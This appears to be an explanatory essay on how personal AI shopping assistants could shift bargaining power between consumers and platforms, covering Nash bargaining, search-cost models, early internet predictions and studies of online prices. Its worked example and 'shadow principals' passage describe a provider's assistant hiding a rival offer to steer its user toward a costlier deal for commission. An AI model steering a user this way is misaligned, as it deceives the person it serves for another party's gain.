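# Personal AI assistants and the balance of bargaining power between individuals and platforms

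## What bargaining power is and how an assistant could change it

A personal AI assistant is software that advises or acts for one person using a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. It can compare insurance quotes, haggle with a car dealer by email or order the week's groceries. An assistant that takes such steps itself, instead of only answering questions, is called an agent. Human agents such as lawyers and estate agents have long done such work, but few households would hire one to buy a washing machine. Software may be cheap enough to change that, and could get ordinary people better terms from companies that have more time, information and expertise than they do. It could also give a new advantage to whoever runs the software.

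Most purchases through an assistant involve four parties: the user, the seller, a marketplace and the assistant provider, which is the company that runs the assistant. A marketplace is one kind of platform, meaning a company that runs the place where other parties meet and sets its rules. Search engines and app stores are platforms too. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives Amazon as an example. Sellers there must follow the company's formats and policies, shoppers must search and pay through its interface, and Amazon decides the ranking and collects referral fees. One company can be several of these parties at once. Amazon runs the marketplace, sells its own goods on it and supplies Rufus, an assistant for its shoppers.

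### Three things "empowerment" can mean

A trade produces a surplus, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. If a bicycle is worth 500 to the buyer and costs the shop 300, the surplus is 200, and the price determines how the two sides split it. Bargaining power is the ability to secure a larger share.

An assistant could leave its user with more surplus without raising the user's share. Suppose a buyer used to get 20 out of a surplus of 40. The assistant finds a product that suits the buyer much better, which raises the surplus to 70, but the seller and the provider take 45 of it. The buyer now gets 25, which is 5 more than before, but the buyer's share has fallen from a half to just over a third.

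Control over the terms of exchange is a further, separate matter. It covers who may deal with whom, which offers appear first, what data changes hands and what happens when something goes wrong. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between the sides as a matchmaker does. They add that some intermediaries also determine what is possible within the relationship, as eBay does when it detects and forbids users' attempts to exchange contact details, so that a buyer and a seller cannot take their business elsewhere. A buyer may get an excellent price on eBay and still have no say in that rule. An assistant could likewise get its user good prices on terms that the provider alone has written.

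### Search costs and outside options

Much of a buyer's weakness comes from not knowing what else is on offer. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, used "search" to mean asking several sellers for their prices, and observed that its main cost is time. In his simple example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. Asking a second lowers the expected price to $2.25, and asking a third lowers it to $2.125. Each further enquiry saves less than the one before, so a sensible buyer stops when the next saving would no longer cover the search cost, which is the time, effort or money needed to find and compare one more offer. An assistant that can query every seller in seconds lowers that cost, making it worthwhile to compare many more offers.

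Difficulty searching for better offers can cost people enough money to matter. *Search Frictions and Market Power in Negotiated-Price Markets* (Allen, Clark and Houde, 2019) estimates a model of search and negotiation using data on Canadian mortgages, where borrowers bargain with banks over the rate. In its estimates, obstacles to search cost the average borrower $12 a month. Half of that was the cost of searching itself, 28% came from banks charging some borrowers more than others (price discrimination), and 22% came from borrowers ending up with the wrong lender.

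Lower search costs do not guarantee lower prices, however. In 1971 the economist Peter Diamond examined a market where buyers search for the best price and sellers anticipate how they will search. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on this work explains that even small search costs pushed prices up to the level a monopolist would charge. If all shops charge the same price and visiting another one costs a dollar, each shop can charge fifty cents more without losing the customer who has already come in. All of them do so, and then each can raise its price again for the same reason. A buyer who holds two quotes at once stops these increases, because each shop then has a reason to undercut the other. An assistant that collects offers side by side therefore helps the buyer more than one that only makes each visit quicker.

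A quote from another seller also affects bargaining with the first. Stigler noted that a buyer won't pay anyone else more than the lowest price they have found. Negotiation theorists generalise this as the outside option, which is what a party gets by walking away. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for AI systems, defines a party's BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement") as the highest value among that party's outside options.

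### The Nash bargaining rule

An outside option limits how bad a deal can be, but it does not settle the price. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that does. Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each fully informed about what the other wants, and set three conditions on their agreement:

- They do not settle for a deal when another would make both better off.
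- If they would pick a certain deal from a long list, they also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.

The only rule that meets all three conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. When the parties can settle in money, each makes the same profit.

Economists later allowed for unequal bargainers by adding weights. Let v be the buyer's value, c the seller's cost, p the price and o what the buyer would gain by buying elsewhere. Assume that the seller has no other customer waiting. The agreed price is the one that maximises

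(v − p − o)ᵇ × (p − c)¹⁻ᵇ

The first bracket is the buyer's gain over the outside option and the second is the seller's. The exponent b, between 0 and 1, is the buyer's bargaining weight. Solving for the price gives

p = b × c + (1 − b) × (v − o)

so the price lies somewhere between the seller's cost and the most the buyer would agree to pay. A larger b brings it closer to cost. A better outside option lowers the upper end of the range.

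Ordinary haggling can produce the same result as the formula. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed two parties who take turns making offers. As the pressure to settle in any one round becomes negligible, the outcome approaches Nash's. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), explains where the weights come from in such a model. When the pressure to settle comes from delay, the more patient party gets more. For example, if the seller loses value from delay at twice the buyer's rate, the buyer gets two-thirds of the surplus.

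Software could supply patience in bargaining. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, recall the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can gain by sending someone else to bargain for them. The best delegate is often less desperate to agree than the person they represent. Human delegates have their own temperaments, but a user could in principle set an AI agent to be exactly as stubborn as is useful. The seller could do the same, and Hadfield and Koh warn that if both sides do this, they may destroy the surplus, since deals that would have helped both would fail.

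In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. When both sides knew each other's limits, buyers got 50% to 56% of the surplus, close to Nash's equal split. When only one side knew both limits, the less informed side took 58% to 70%, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. The less informed agents made bolder opening offers because they did not know how far they could push, while the informed agents opened softly and conceded more. An equal split is therefore a reasonable first estimate when both assistants are well informed, but a poor one otherwise.

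### One purchase, four outcomes

If a buyer values a product at 100 and it costs the seller 60, the surplus is 40. In this example the two have equal weights (b = ½), so the rule maximises the product of their gains.

Without an assistant, the buyer knows of no other seller. The price p maximises (100 − p) × (p − 60). The two factors add up to 40, so their product is largest when they are equal, at 20 each. The price is therefore 80, and the buyer gains 20.

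Now a loyal assistant, one that serves its user even when someone else's interest conflicts, finds a rival offer at 70. The buyer could gain 30 by taking it, so the first seller's price maximises (100 − p − 30) × (p − 60), or (70 − p) × (p − 60). The brackets add up to 10, so their product is largest when each is 5, and the price falls to 65. The buyer gains 35. The seller accepts a profit of 5 because the alternative is no sale.

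Next, suppose that the provider takes 10% of the price from the seller. The seller keeps 0.9p and breaks even only at 66.67, since 90% of 66.67 is 60. The product to maximise is (70 − p) × (0.9p − 60), which peaks halfway between 66.67 and 70, at a price of 68.33. The buyer gains 31.67, the provider receives 6.83 and the seller is left with 1.50.

In the last case, the provider takes the same 10% and also hides the rival offer. The buyer's ceiling returns to 100, and the price settles halfway between 66.67 and 100, at 83.33. The buyer gains 16.67 and the provider 8.33.

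| Situation | Price | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Provider gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0.00 |
| Loyal assistant finds the offer of 70 | 65.00 | 35.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Provider takes 10%, buyer sees the offer | 68.33 | 31.67 | 1.50 | 6.83 |
| Provider takes 10% and hides the offer | 83.33 | 16.67 | 15.00 | 8.33 |

The buyer in the last row is worse off than with no assistant, while the provider earns more than it did by showing the rival offer. The commission alone costs the buyer only 3.33, which leaves the buyer still much better off with the assistant than without it. Hiding the offer costs the buyer a further 15, of which the provider gets only 1.50. The other 13.50 goes to the seller, who could therefore afford to pay the provider much more to keep the offer hidden.

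This buyer could ignore the assistant, go straight to the seller and pay 80, so the loss lasts only as long as the buyer does not notice it or finds shopping alone too much trouble. Kapoor and colleagues think heavy use leads to this, because people who leave everyday purchases to an agent have fewer occasions to check prices themselves.

Economists also disagree about whether a rival offer of 70 would lower the price from 80 to 65. In the turn-taking model that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein survey, an outside option has no effect unless it beats what the party would get by continuing to bargain. If it does, the party gets exactly what the option is worth, so the price would fall only to 70. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested both predictions on people in *An Outside Option Experiment*, and the turn-taking model's prediction performed well against the conventional split. Under the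 conventional split, any rival quote below 100 helps the buyer, but in the turn-taking model a quote of 85 doesn't help a buyer who could have bargained to 80 anyway. The last row of the table is the same in the turn-taking model, and the provider still earns more by hiding the offer. Its cut is 8.33 if the buyer never sees the offer and 7, on a price of 70, if the buyer does.

Many consumers never bargain and just take or leave a fixed price. The loyal assistant's offer is still worth 30 to them, because they buy from the rival without negotiating. Individual bargaining may become more common. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, suggest that agents could replace some single market prices with prices that each buyer and seller negotiate.

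### What decides which outcome a user gets

The example assumes that the assistant knows the product is worth 100 to this user and can bargain competently. Knowing the user's valuation may be hard because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, nobody can spell out their preferences over every possible choice in advance. A stronger model also does not necessarily win its user a larger share. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models tended towards balanced splits instead of favouring their own side. How capable assistants are, and whether that capability gets users better prices, are empirical questions.

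The offer of 70 doesn't help a buyer whose assistant cannot access it. According to Stocker and Lehr, assistants can be expected to let people switch freely between platforms only if the assistants have access to information. A marketplace may refuse to let outside software read its listings, and a provider may connect its assistant only to sellers with which it has an agreement.

The aims of parties other than the user, such as the provider or an advertiser, can also shape what an assistant does. Stocker and Lehr call these parties "shadow principals". In the last row of the table, the provider is a shadow principal and its assistant is steering, which means guiding the user towards an option that pays someone else when another would serve the user better. A provider that depends on commissions or advertising has a motive to do this, and the user may be unable to find out.

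The example holds the cost at 60 and the rival's price at 70, but once many customers use assistants, real sellers can change their prices or make them harder to compare, which economists call obfuscation. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching and contracting easier but also to cause congestion and obfuscation, and they treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) found that in one simulated rental market, buyers with assistants kept about two-thirds of what they would have gained if sellers had not reacted.

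## What advocates of personal computers and the internet predicted, 1974 to 1997

The hope that computers would strengthen ordinary people against large organisations is older than the web. In the early 1970s, governments, universities and big companies owned most computers, and specialists decided what to do with them. Nelson (1974), in *Computer Lib*, wrote that "any nitwit can understand computers" and blamed the public's confusion partly on computer people who would not explain things or answer questions. Extracts from the book on Whiki's page *Nelson 1974* include the slogan "computer power to the people" and describe the computer as an all-purpose machine. Because such a machine does what its controller wants, Nelson wanted individuals to understand and control computers themselves.

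According to *Ted Nelson* (dusan, 2012), a post on the online archive Monoskop, Nelson credited as an inspiration the *Whole Earth Catalog*, Stewart Brand's guide to tools and books for people who wanted to depend less on institutions. Brand's circle thought of the computer as another such tool. Brand had announced in *Rolling Stone* in 1972 that computers were coming to the people, and he wrote a foreword for the 1987 edition of Nelson's book.

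The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked this reasoning in "Mythinformation", an essay in his 1986 book *The Whale and the Reactor*. He thought computer enthusiasts relied on a chain of weak assumptions: that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information will therefore spread power more evenly. He expected the largest gains to go to organisations that already had the money and staff to exploit the machines. A home computer, he remarked, makes its owner no more a match for the National Security Agency than a hang glider does for the US Air Force. Bargaining power is also relative, so a household that gains the ability to compare prices may still lose ground to a shop that can analyse a million customers.

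### Why cheaper communication should favour markets

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made a more precise prediction in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986). The paper distinguishes two ways of organising supply. In a market, a buyer chooses among many sellers. In a hierarchy, managers decide and the buyer has a single supplier, often a department of the same firm. Markets usually have lower production costs because one supplier's equipment serves many customers, but they have higher coordination costs because buyers must find suppliers, compare them and guard against being cheated.

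*Electronic markets and electronic hierarchies* (1987) predicted that cheaper communication would cause an overall shift towards markets, an idea that became known as the electronic markets hypothesis. Suppose a carmaker can make a part for 100 or buy it for 85. Coordination adds 10 if the carmaker manages its own production, and 30 if it has to find and supervise an outside supplier. Making the part is cheaper, at 110 against 115. If computers halve both coordination costs, making it costs 105 and buying it costs 100, so the carmaker switches to buying. Cheaper communication helps both arrangements, but it helps markets more because their coordination costs are higher to begin with.

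Malone and colleagues took their main example from air travel. After airlines introduced computerised reservation systems, the share of bookings made through travel agents instead of the airlines' own sales departments rose from 35% to 70%. This shift from hierarchy to market fit their prediction, but it also greatly benefited travel agents, who were middlemen.

Malone and colleagues expected competition and law to remove bias from electronic markets, as had happened in airline booking, at least for standard products that are easy to describe. United Airlines' first system let agents book only United flights. American Airlines responded with a system that included every airline but listed American's flights first, and United soon copied it. Rival airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, eventually forced both companies to drop the biased listings. Malone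 and colleagues advised companies running similar systems to prepare for this by finding ways to earn money from operating the market itself.

They also predicted a further stage, in which "automated buyers' agents" would help buyers who might be overwhelmed by the choice in an unbiased market. The agents would apply each traveller's own rules about cost, departure times, stops and window seats, and any remaining bias would favour the buyer. This is close to today's idea of a loyal personal assistant. However, the only example they gave of bias disappearing had required a regulator.

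### How lower search costs bring prices down

Malone and colleagues were mainly concerned with how firms organise supply. Yannis Bakos, an information systems researcher, asked how sellers' profits would change if buyers could compare offers more easily. Bakos (1991) applied economists' models of search to electronic markets and found that lower search costs would affect the market power of both buyers and sellers. *Reducing Buyer Search Costs* (Bakos, 1997) modelled a market with many sellers and differing products, where buyers look for a good match as well as a low price.

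The model places buyers' tastes and sellers' products around a circle with a circumference of 1. A product at distance d from a buyer's taste costs that buyer t × d in lost satisfaction. Learning one more seller's price and product costs c. Production costs nothing, so the price p is all profit. The price then follows in four steps:

1. A buyer has found a product at distance d and considers one more enquiry. If all sellers charge the same, the next product is a better match with probability 2d, and a better match saves td/2 on average. The expected saving is td².
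2. The buyer stops searching once td² is no more than c, which means accepting any product within a distance of √(c/t). Cheaper search makes buyers choosier.
3. Each seller can therefore sell only to buyers within that distance. A small price cut of δ extends its reach by δ/t on each side, which raises its sales by a fraction δ/√(ct). The cut also costs it a fraction δ/p of its profit on each sale.
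4. Undercutting pays as long as p is above √(ct), so prices settle at p = √(ct).

When search gets cheaper, each seller's pool of willing buyers shrinks, and the same price cut brings in proportionally more customers. Sellers therefore have more reason to undercut each other. If t is 100, for example, the model gives these averages:

| Cost of one enquiry | Enquiries made | Spent on search | Lost to poor match | Price | Buyer's total cost |
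|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The buyer makes twice as many enquiries but spends half as much on them. Half of the total saving of 20 comes out of sellers' profits, and the other half is new surplus from better matches and less effort. As search costs approach zero, the price approaches the cost of production if there are very many sellers. With only a few, each keeps some profit because its rivals' products are poor substitutes.

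In Diamond's market, products were identical, and even a small search cost led to monopoly prices. Here products differ and buyers keep looking for a better match, so sellers cannot count on keeping the buyers who have already visited them.

The result also depends on which information becomes easy to get. If buyers can see every price without effort but must work to learn about products, a seller that discounts slightly gets the first visit from every buyer, and with enough sellers prices fall to cost. If buyers can compare products without effort but must work to learn prices, each buyer goes straight to the best match and has little reason to look further. Sellers can then charge the monopoly price and take between half and three-quarters of the surplus. An assistant that is good at finding the right product but poor at comparing prices could therefore strengthen sellers.

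Bakos expected sellers to resist lower profits. In 1987 Salomon Brothers led the big American trading firms in defeating a proposal for computerised price quotes on Eurobonds. Airlines offered several hundred thousand fares at a time, which made prices hard to compare. When American Airlines tried to simplify its fares, its competitors resisted and the change lasted only weeks.

An intermediary could also keep much of the gain. Bakos calculated that it could charge buyers up to the full amount it saved them, and that a powerful one might extract money from sellers too by threatening to exclude them. From 1980 to 1982 American Airlines had a gross margin of 40% on its reservation system, while its flights yielded as little as 5%. Even so, Bakos thought travellers were the only group certain to benefit in the long run, because the reservation systems had begun to compete with each other.

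### "Friction-free" capitalism and a cyberspace without governments

Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, brought similar ideas to a mass audience in *The Road Ahead* (1995), which has a chapter called "Friction-Free Capitalism". In passages collected in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, Gates forecast "low-friction, low-overhead capitalism" with plentiful market information and low transaction costs, which would be "a shopper's heaven". He also expected producers to see much more efficiently what buyers want, and he counted this as a benefit to consumers everywhere. But a seller that knows what a buyer wants may also know how much that buyer will pay, and Gates's argument depends on competition to stop the seller from using this knowledge to raise the price.

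The phrase also caught on in politics. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Friction-Free’ Economy Rhetoric Holds a Time Bomb* (1996) reports that it was a popular subject at a 1995 meeting on "Cyberspace and the American Dream" sponsored by Republican politician Newt Gingrich's think tank.

In February 1996, John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" in protest at a new US telecommunications law. He told governments that they had no authority over the places where people meet online. Barlow reasoned that governments ultimately rule by physical force, but people online have no bodies to coerce and are scattered across many countries. He predicted that rules would instead grow out of ethics and enlightened self-interest, in a world that anyone could enter regardless of economic power.

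Barlow mentioned companies mainly as outdated industries seeking legal protection, and did not consider that a company might set the rules of online life. The declaration also conflicts with the airline example, because Barlow wanted the law kept out, while Malone and colleagues expected it to help remove bias from electronic markets.

### Software agents that serve one person

At MIT's Media Lab, Nicholas Negroponte and Pattie Maes expected individuals to have their own software agents. In *Being Digital* (1995), excerpted by Elon University, Negroponte compared the ideal computer interface to "a well-trained English butler" who answers the phone, recognises callers and knows when to interrupt. The agent would know its field and its user's tastes and acquaintances, so people could delegate tasks instead of operating the computer step by step. In a 1994 article, also in Elon's collection,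 Maes wrote that the agent would acquire this knowledge from its user and from other people's agents.

In a 1994 *Wired* essay quoted by Elon University, Negroponte warned that the agents we trust most also know the most about us, and noted that butlers and maids have testified against their employers. He wrote that people were comfortable with an all-knowing agent in their pocket or television set, but rightly less so with one on the network. He doubted, however, that a single all-seeing agent would emerge. In an extract from *Being Digital* at Elon University, he predicted many small programs and appliances, each good at one thing and able to communicate with the others.

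The literary agent John Brockman raised a harder objection when he interviewed Maes for his website, Edge. Brockman said that unless people configured their own agents or paid for a service they strictly controlled, their agents would belong to a search engine or a bookseller. Maes replied that the data would belong to the user alone, and pointed to the Open Profiling Standard. Netscape and Firefly, a company Maes had co-founded, had proposed the standard, and Microsoft later joined them. The browser would store a user's profile, and websites would have to ask for each item, such as age or musical taste. The user could refuse, or agree in return for something of value.

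This addressed only part of Brockman's point. The standard would limit what a website could learn about its visitors, but a bookseller's agent could still recommend the books that earned the bookseller the most.

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, rejected agents altogether. In *Agents of Alienation*, he argued that if people saw the world through agents, advertising would become the art of controlling those agents, by bribery, hacking or any other means. Agents would also be far more alike than people are, which would make them a new bottleneck for information. His deepest worry was that users would simplify their own habits and wishes to suit the program. He did not object to software that let users read and edit its model of them, but he thought such a program would no longer be an agent. Negroponte called it irresponsible to present this argument in public.

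### Whether middlemen would disappear

If buyers could find producers directly, they might not need shops, brokers or travel agents. People called this "disintermediation". *Being Digital*, a column in the hi-fi magazine Stereophile, quotes Negroponte's view that buying direct would be cheaper for customers and more profitable for makers of toys, cars and clothes. The makers hesitated because selling direct would offend retailers, their largest outlet.

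Many writers at the time disagreed that the internet would eliminate middlemen. The Economist's *Facts and friction* (1996) predicted that it was more likely to help them thrive, since their work lowers the cost of trading. In an interview with Schindler, the forecaster Paul Saffo called disintermediation "just dead wrong". He argued that cheaper transactions make new kinds of deals possible, which makes the market more complex and creates room for new kinds of middlemen.

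Resnick, Zeckhauser and Avery (1995) wrote in *Roles for Electronic Brokers* that these new middlemen could match buyers with products, keep buyers' identities private, collect other customers' opinions and insure against cheating. They warned that some of this work might be a natural monopoly, meaning that one provider does it more efficiently than several. A rating service, for example, works best when it has everybody's ratings. They recommended separating brokers from sellers at the start, because a film recommendation service owned by Disney might favour Disney's films. Allowing mergers later would be easy, whereas splitting up integrated companies would be disruptive.

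The best early evidence supported the dissenters, though it was thin. *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries* (Bailey and Bakos, 1997) examined thirteen firms in electronic markets through student projects and interviews with managers. The firms generally reported less need for intermediaries to combine orders and more need for them to provide security and verify identities. In consumer markets, matching buyers with products also became more important. The sample was small and the firms were judging their own markets, so the study could show that new roles were appearing but not how common they were.

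### Four claims that can be tested

These writers did not share a single theory, and some of them would have rejected parts of this list. Between them, though, they left four predictions that later evidence can check:

- **Prices fall and converge.** Online prices should be closer to sellers' costs, and different sellers should charge similar amounts for the same product. Convergence alone proves little. In Bakos's model all sellers charge the same price even when search is expensive, so profit margins matter too.
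- **Middlemen disappear.** A growing share of trade should go directly from producer to buyer, and whatever intermediaries remain should take a smaller cut.
- **Small producers gain ground.** Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, described the reasoning in *From Places to Spaces*. A band that can send music straight to its fans no longer has to press discs, truck them across the country and fight for display space in shops. If that is right, large firms' share of sales should fall.
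- **Users control their own software and data.** People should be able to decide what their software does for them, see and change what it knows about them, and refuse to pass that information on.

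## The first shopping agents and what happened to prices, 1995 to 2009

In 1995 Jeff Leane built BargainFinder, the first program to compare prices across online shops, as an internal project at Andersen Consulting. According to Crowston and MacInnes in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*, a shopper entered the name and artist of a CD, and the program fetched its price from the searchable catalogues of several shops.

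Several music shops blocked BargainFinder, which compared their CD prices. If one shop was cheapest for every CD, the others could only lose customers to it, but most shops stood to win some sales as well as lose some if the cheapest shop varied from CD to CD. uVision, a similar program for computer products, appeared to have the cooperation of many sellers. BargainFinder soon disappeared, but the dispute over whether a shop may block a customer's software later reached the courts.

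Kasbah, built by Pattie Maes's group at MIT, also used agents to negotiate prices. The user gave an agent a target price, a limit and a deadline, and chose how quickly it should concede. The agent then looked for other agents offering the right goods and made them offers. If a buyer hoped to pay 50 but would go up to 100, an agent that raised its bid at a steady rate would offer 75 halfway to the deadline. One that followed a quadratic curve would offer only 62.50 at that point and raise its bid faster near the end. Users could easily understand these rules, but a seller who recognised the curve could profit by waiting. The agents also judged offers by price alone.

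*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a one-day trial in which about 200 people traded through a version of Kasbah for six hours. A trial that short could show whether people were able to use such agents, but not how sellers would adapt to them. In *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, Guttman, Moukas and Maes thought agents were best suited to purchases where buyers can easily state what they want and risk little if they choose badly. Music CDs fit that description well.

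The programs that survived became services run by larger companies. In October 1997 the search site Excite bought Netbot, whose shopping agent Jango queried many shops at once, and moved the software onto its own site. Jango now belonged to a search engine, an outcome John Brockman had put to Maes as an objection. Taylor (1999) told readers of *Time* in *Bot Till You Drop* that every shopping website needed a bargain-hunting agent, and gave Amazon as the example. Shoppers usually paid nothing for these services, which made their money from sellers. Yahoo, for instance, collected a royalty on every sale that merchants made through its shopping pages.

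### Why seeing two prices at once matters so much

Economic theory gave reasons to expect large effects from such simple programs. *A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971) describes a market in which even tiny search costs keep prices at the monopoly level, because each shop can charge slightly more without losing the customers who have already come in. *Price search and obfuscation*, by the economist Sara Fisher Ellison, sets out a modern proof, which also shows why no shop gains by cutting its price. Buyers learn a shop's price only by visiting it, so people on their way to other shops don't see the cut, and it wins no new customers.

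Neither the number of shops nor the size of the search cost affects prices, as long as that cost stays above zero. Lowering the cost of a visit from ten dollars to ten cents leaves prices unchanged.

Ellison considers this too stark to describe real markets, where prices for identical goods vary and some people shop around. Dale Stahl's 1989 model addresses this by assuming that some buyers can see every price at no cost. As these buyers' share of the market grows from none to all, average prices fall smoothly from the monopoly level to the sellers' cost.

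Suppose two shops sell an identical product that costs them nothing and is worth 100 to each of 100 buyers. If nobody compares prices, both shops charge 100. If 50 buyers see both prices and the other 50 pick a shop at random, each shop can still charge 100 and sell only to its 25 customers who don't compare, earning 2,500. In equilibrium each shop earns exactly that on average, so the 100 buyers pay 5,000 in total, an average of 50 each. A rival could slightly undercut any fixed price, so the shops keep varying their prices between 33 and 100. Buyers who compare pay about 45 on average and the others pay about 55, so the buyers who don't compare still save about 45 each, almost as much as the 55 saved by those who do.

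Diamond assumed that buyers collect prices one at a time and spend time or effort on each. An AI assistant changes that, and it could also lead many people who never compared prices to compare them every time. But it can't compare prices it can't see. If a shop reveals its price only after a login, a phone call or a long form, checking that price still takes time or effort, and Diamond's reasoning still applies to that shop.

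### Books, music and life insurance

The first studies of online prices had conflicting results. *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (Brown and Goolsbee, 2000) cites early work on cars, books, CDs and software that found higher prices online than in ordinary shops. For *Frictionless Commerce?* (2000), Erik Brynjolfsson and Michael Smith collected more than 8,500 book and CD prices from 41 online and conventional retailers over 15 months. They found that online prices were 9% to 16% lower, depending on how they counted tax, delivery and the cost of a shopping trip.

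Online prices had not converged. Retailers' prices for the same item differed by an average of 33% for books and 25% for CDs. When Brynjolfsson and Smith gave more weight to retailers with larger market shares, the spread was smaller online than offline, because a few well-known retailers dominated online sales. Many shoppers evidently preferred a shop they knew to the cheapest one.

These comparisons treated ordinary shops' prices as given, so they could not show whether the internet had lowered those too. Brown and Goolsbee's study, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2002, could show this for term life insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within a set period. The product is simple, and from about 1996 a group of websites compared insurers' prices for it. Users answered a medical questionnaire, got dozens of quotes within seconds, and then bought from an insurer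 offline in the usual way.

Brown and Goolsbee had details of nearly 11,000 policies sold between 1992 and 1997, but didn't know whether each buyer had used the internet. So they used a survey of almost 100,000 people to work out how fast internet use had grown among people of each age, state, occupation and income. If comparison sites were lowering prices, prices should have fallen fastest for the groups that went online fastest.

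They did. By 1997 an identical policy cost about 32% less than in 1992 in the three states with the most internet use, and 13% less in the four with the least. Two further checks make a coincidence unlikely:

- Internet use had no effect on term prices before the comparison sites existed.
- It had no effect at any time on whole life insurance, a more complicated product that includes savings and that the sites did not cover. Until 1995 both kinds of insurance had become cheaper at the same rate, by about 7% in all. Term prices then dropped sharply while whole life prices stayed level.

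Brown and Goolsbee estimated that the growth of the internet cut term life insurance prices by 8% to 15%. New policies brought in about $1.44 billion a year, so buyers gained $115 million to $215 million annually, mostly at insurers' expense. By 1999, only about 5% of internet users had ever looked up life insurance online, so a small group of people who compared prices seems to have lowered them for many others, as in the two-shop example. Price differences within a group first widened as more people compared, then narrowed once the share passed about 5%. Stahl's model predicts this pattern because prices in it are uniform when either nobody or everybody compares.

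The data did not identify the insurers, so some of the apparent saving could have come from buyers moving to companies with worse service, which would make the true gain smaller.

### How sellers of computer memory responded

Insurers had little time to react before the data ended, but sellers on Pricewatch, a website that listed computer parts from cheapest to most expensive, had more. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) recorded the site's prices for memory modules every hour from May 2000 to May 2001. They matched these prices to the sales and costs of a retailer with two websites, each selling a low-, medium- and high-quality version of every module.

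Sellers of the cheapest version competed fiercely. The price elasticity of low-quality modules, meaning the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%, ranged from −17 to −33. At −25, a seller that raises its price by 1% loses about a quarter of its sales. A site that fell from first to seventh place on Pricewatch lost 83% of its low-quality sales of one common module, though on average only about $7 separated the cheapest offer from the twelfth.

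Sellers responded by making their offers harder to compare. Pricewatch at first ranked offers without counting delivery, so some sellers listed a module at $1 and added $40 for "shipping and handling" at checkout. Pricewatch then capped the charge for standard delivery at $11. One company responded by announcing that orders with standard delivery would get lower priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch eventually ranked offers by the total price including delivery, which worked for customers who were content with the slowest service.

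Other tricks concerned the product and the terms of sale. Some sellers offered no warranty and charged 20% of the price for returns. Some quoted the listed price only by telephone. One shop's order page had several upgrades already selected, and customers had to find and untick each one. Sellers also advertised goods they had deliberately made worse. The cheapest processors came without a fan. An experienced installer could attach one in under a minute, but a beginner might snap a pin and ruin a $200 chip.

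Shops used the poor products to attract buyers for better ones. A higher place on the low-quality list also raised a site's sales of better modules, because shoppers used Pricewatch to choose a few shops and then looked for something decent on their sites. Diamond's argument applies again here. Shoppers have to visit another shop's site and read its terms to learn what it charges for an upgrade, so each shop can charge a high price for its own upgrades.

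In ordinary competition, shops would use these profits to cut the bait product's price further and attract more customers. Ellison and Ellison explain that shops did not spend all the profits this way because deeper discounts mostly attract bargain hunters who won't upgrade. When one of the retailer's sites was first on a list for larger modules, 63% of the units it sold were low-quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth. For one common module, the elasticity of demand alone implied a markup of about 4% of the price. Accounting for the shortage of upgraders among new customers roughly doubled the estimate to 8%, close to the actual markup.

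| Quality of the common module | Markup as a share of price |
|---|---|
| Low | −0.7% |
| Medium | 17.3% |
| High | 27.3% |
| All sales | 7.7% |

Across all the modules studied, the average markup was about 12%, compared with the 3% to 6% expected from the elasticities alone. Obfuscation therefore raised profits, but not to monopoly levels. The retailer made only $5 to $10 on an average sale of the smaller modules, and customers who accepted the basic version got it at roughly cost. These figures come from a single retailer in an unusually competitive part of the market, so they are better evidence of how obfuscation works than of how much it typically earns.

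An honest seller could not easily opt out, because a decent module with fair terms would have appeared below dozens of cheaper offers, where few people would have seen it. Pricewatch could rank modules by price but couldn't search for good quality and reasonable terms. A language model can read a returns policy, add up the full cost and ignore preselected extras, so sellers gain much less by hiding them. Automatic reading can also go wrong. When Ellison and Ellison searched Yahoo! Shopping for a memory module in 2001, the five lowest prices came from merchants who had got the software to read their price as zero. A human visitor could easily see the real prices, which were 50% to 100% above Pricewatch's.

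### Why a comparison site may not want the lowest prices

Pricewatch fought obfuscation, but a comparison site can also profit from keeping sellers' prices different. Baye and Morgan (2001), in *Information Gatekeepers on the Internet and the Competitiveness of Homogeneous Product Markets*, modelled a single "gatekeeper" site that can charge sellers to list their prices and buyers to see them. Each seller has a home market of buyers who, without the site, would know only that seller.

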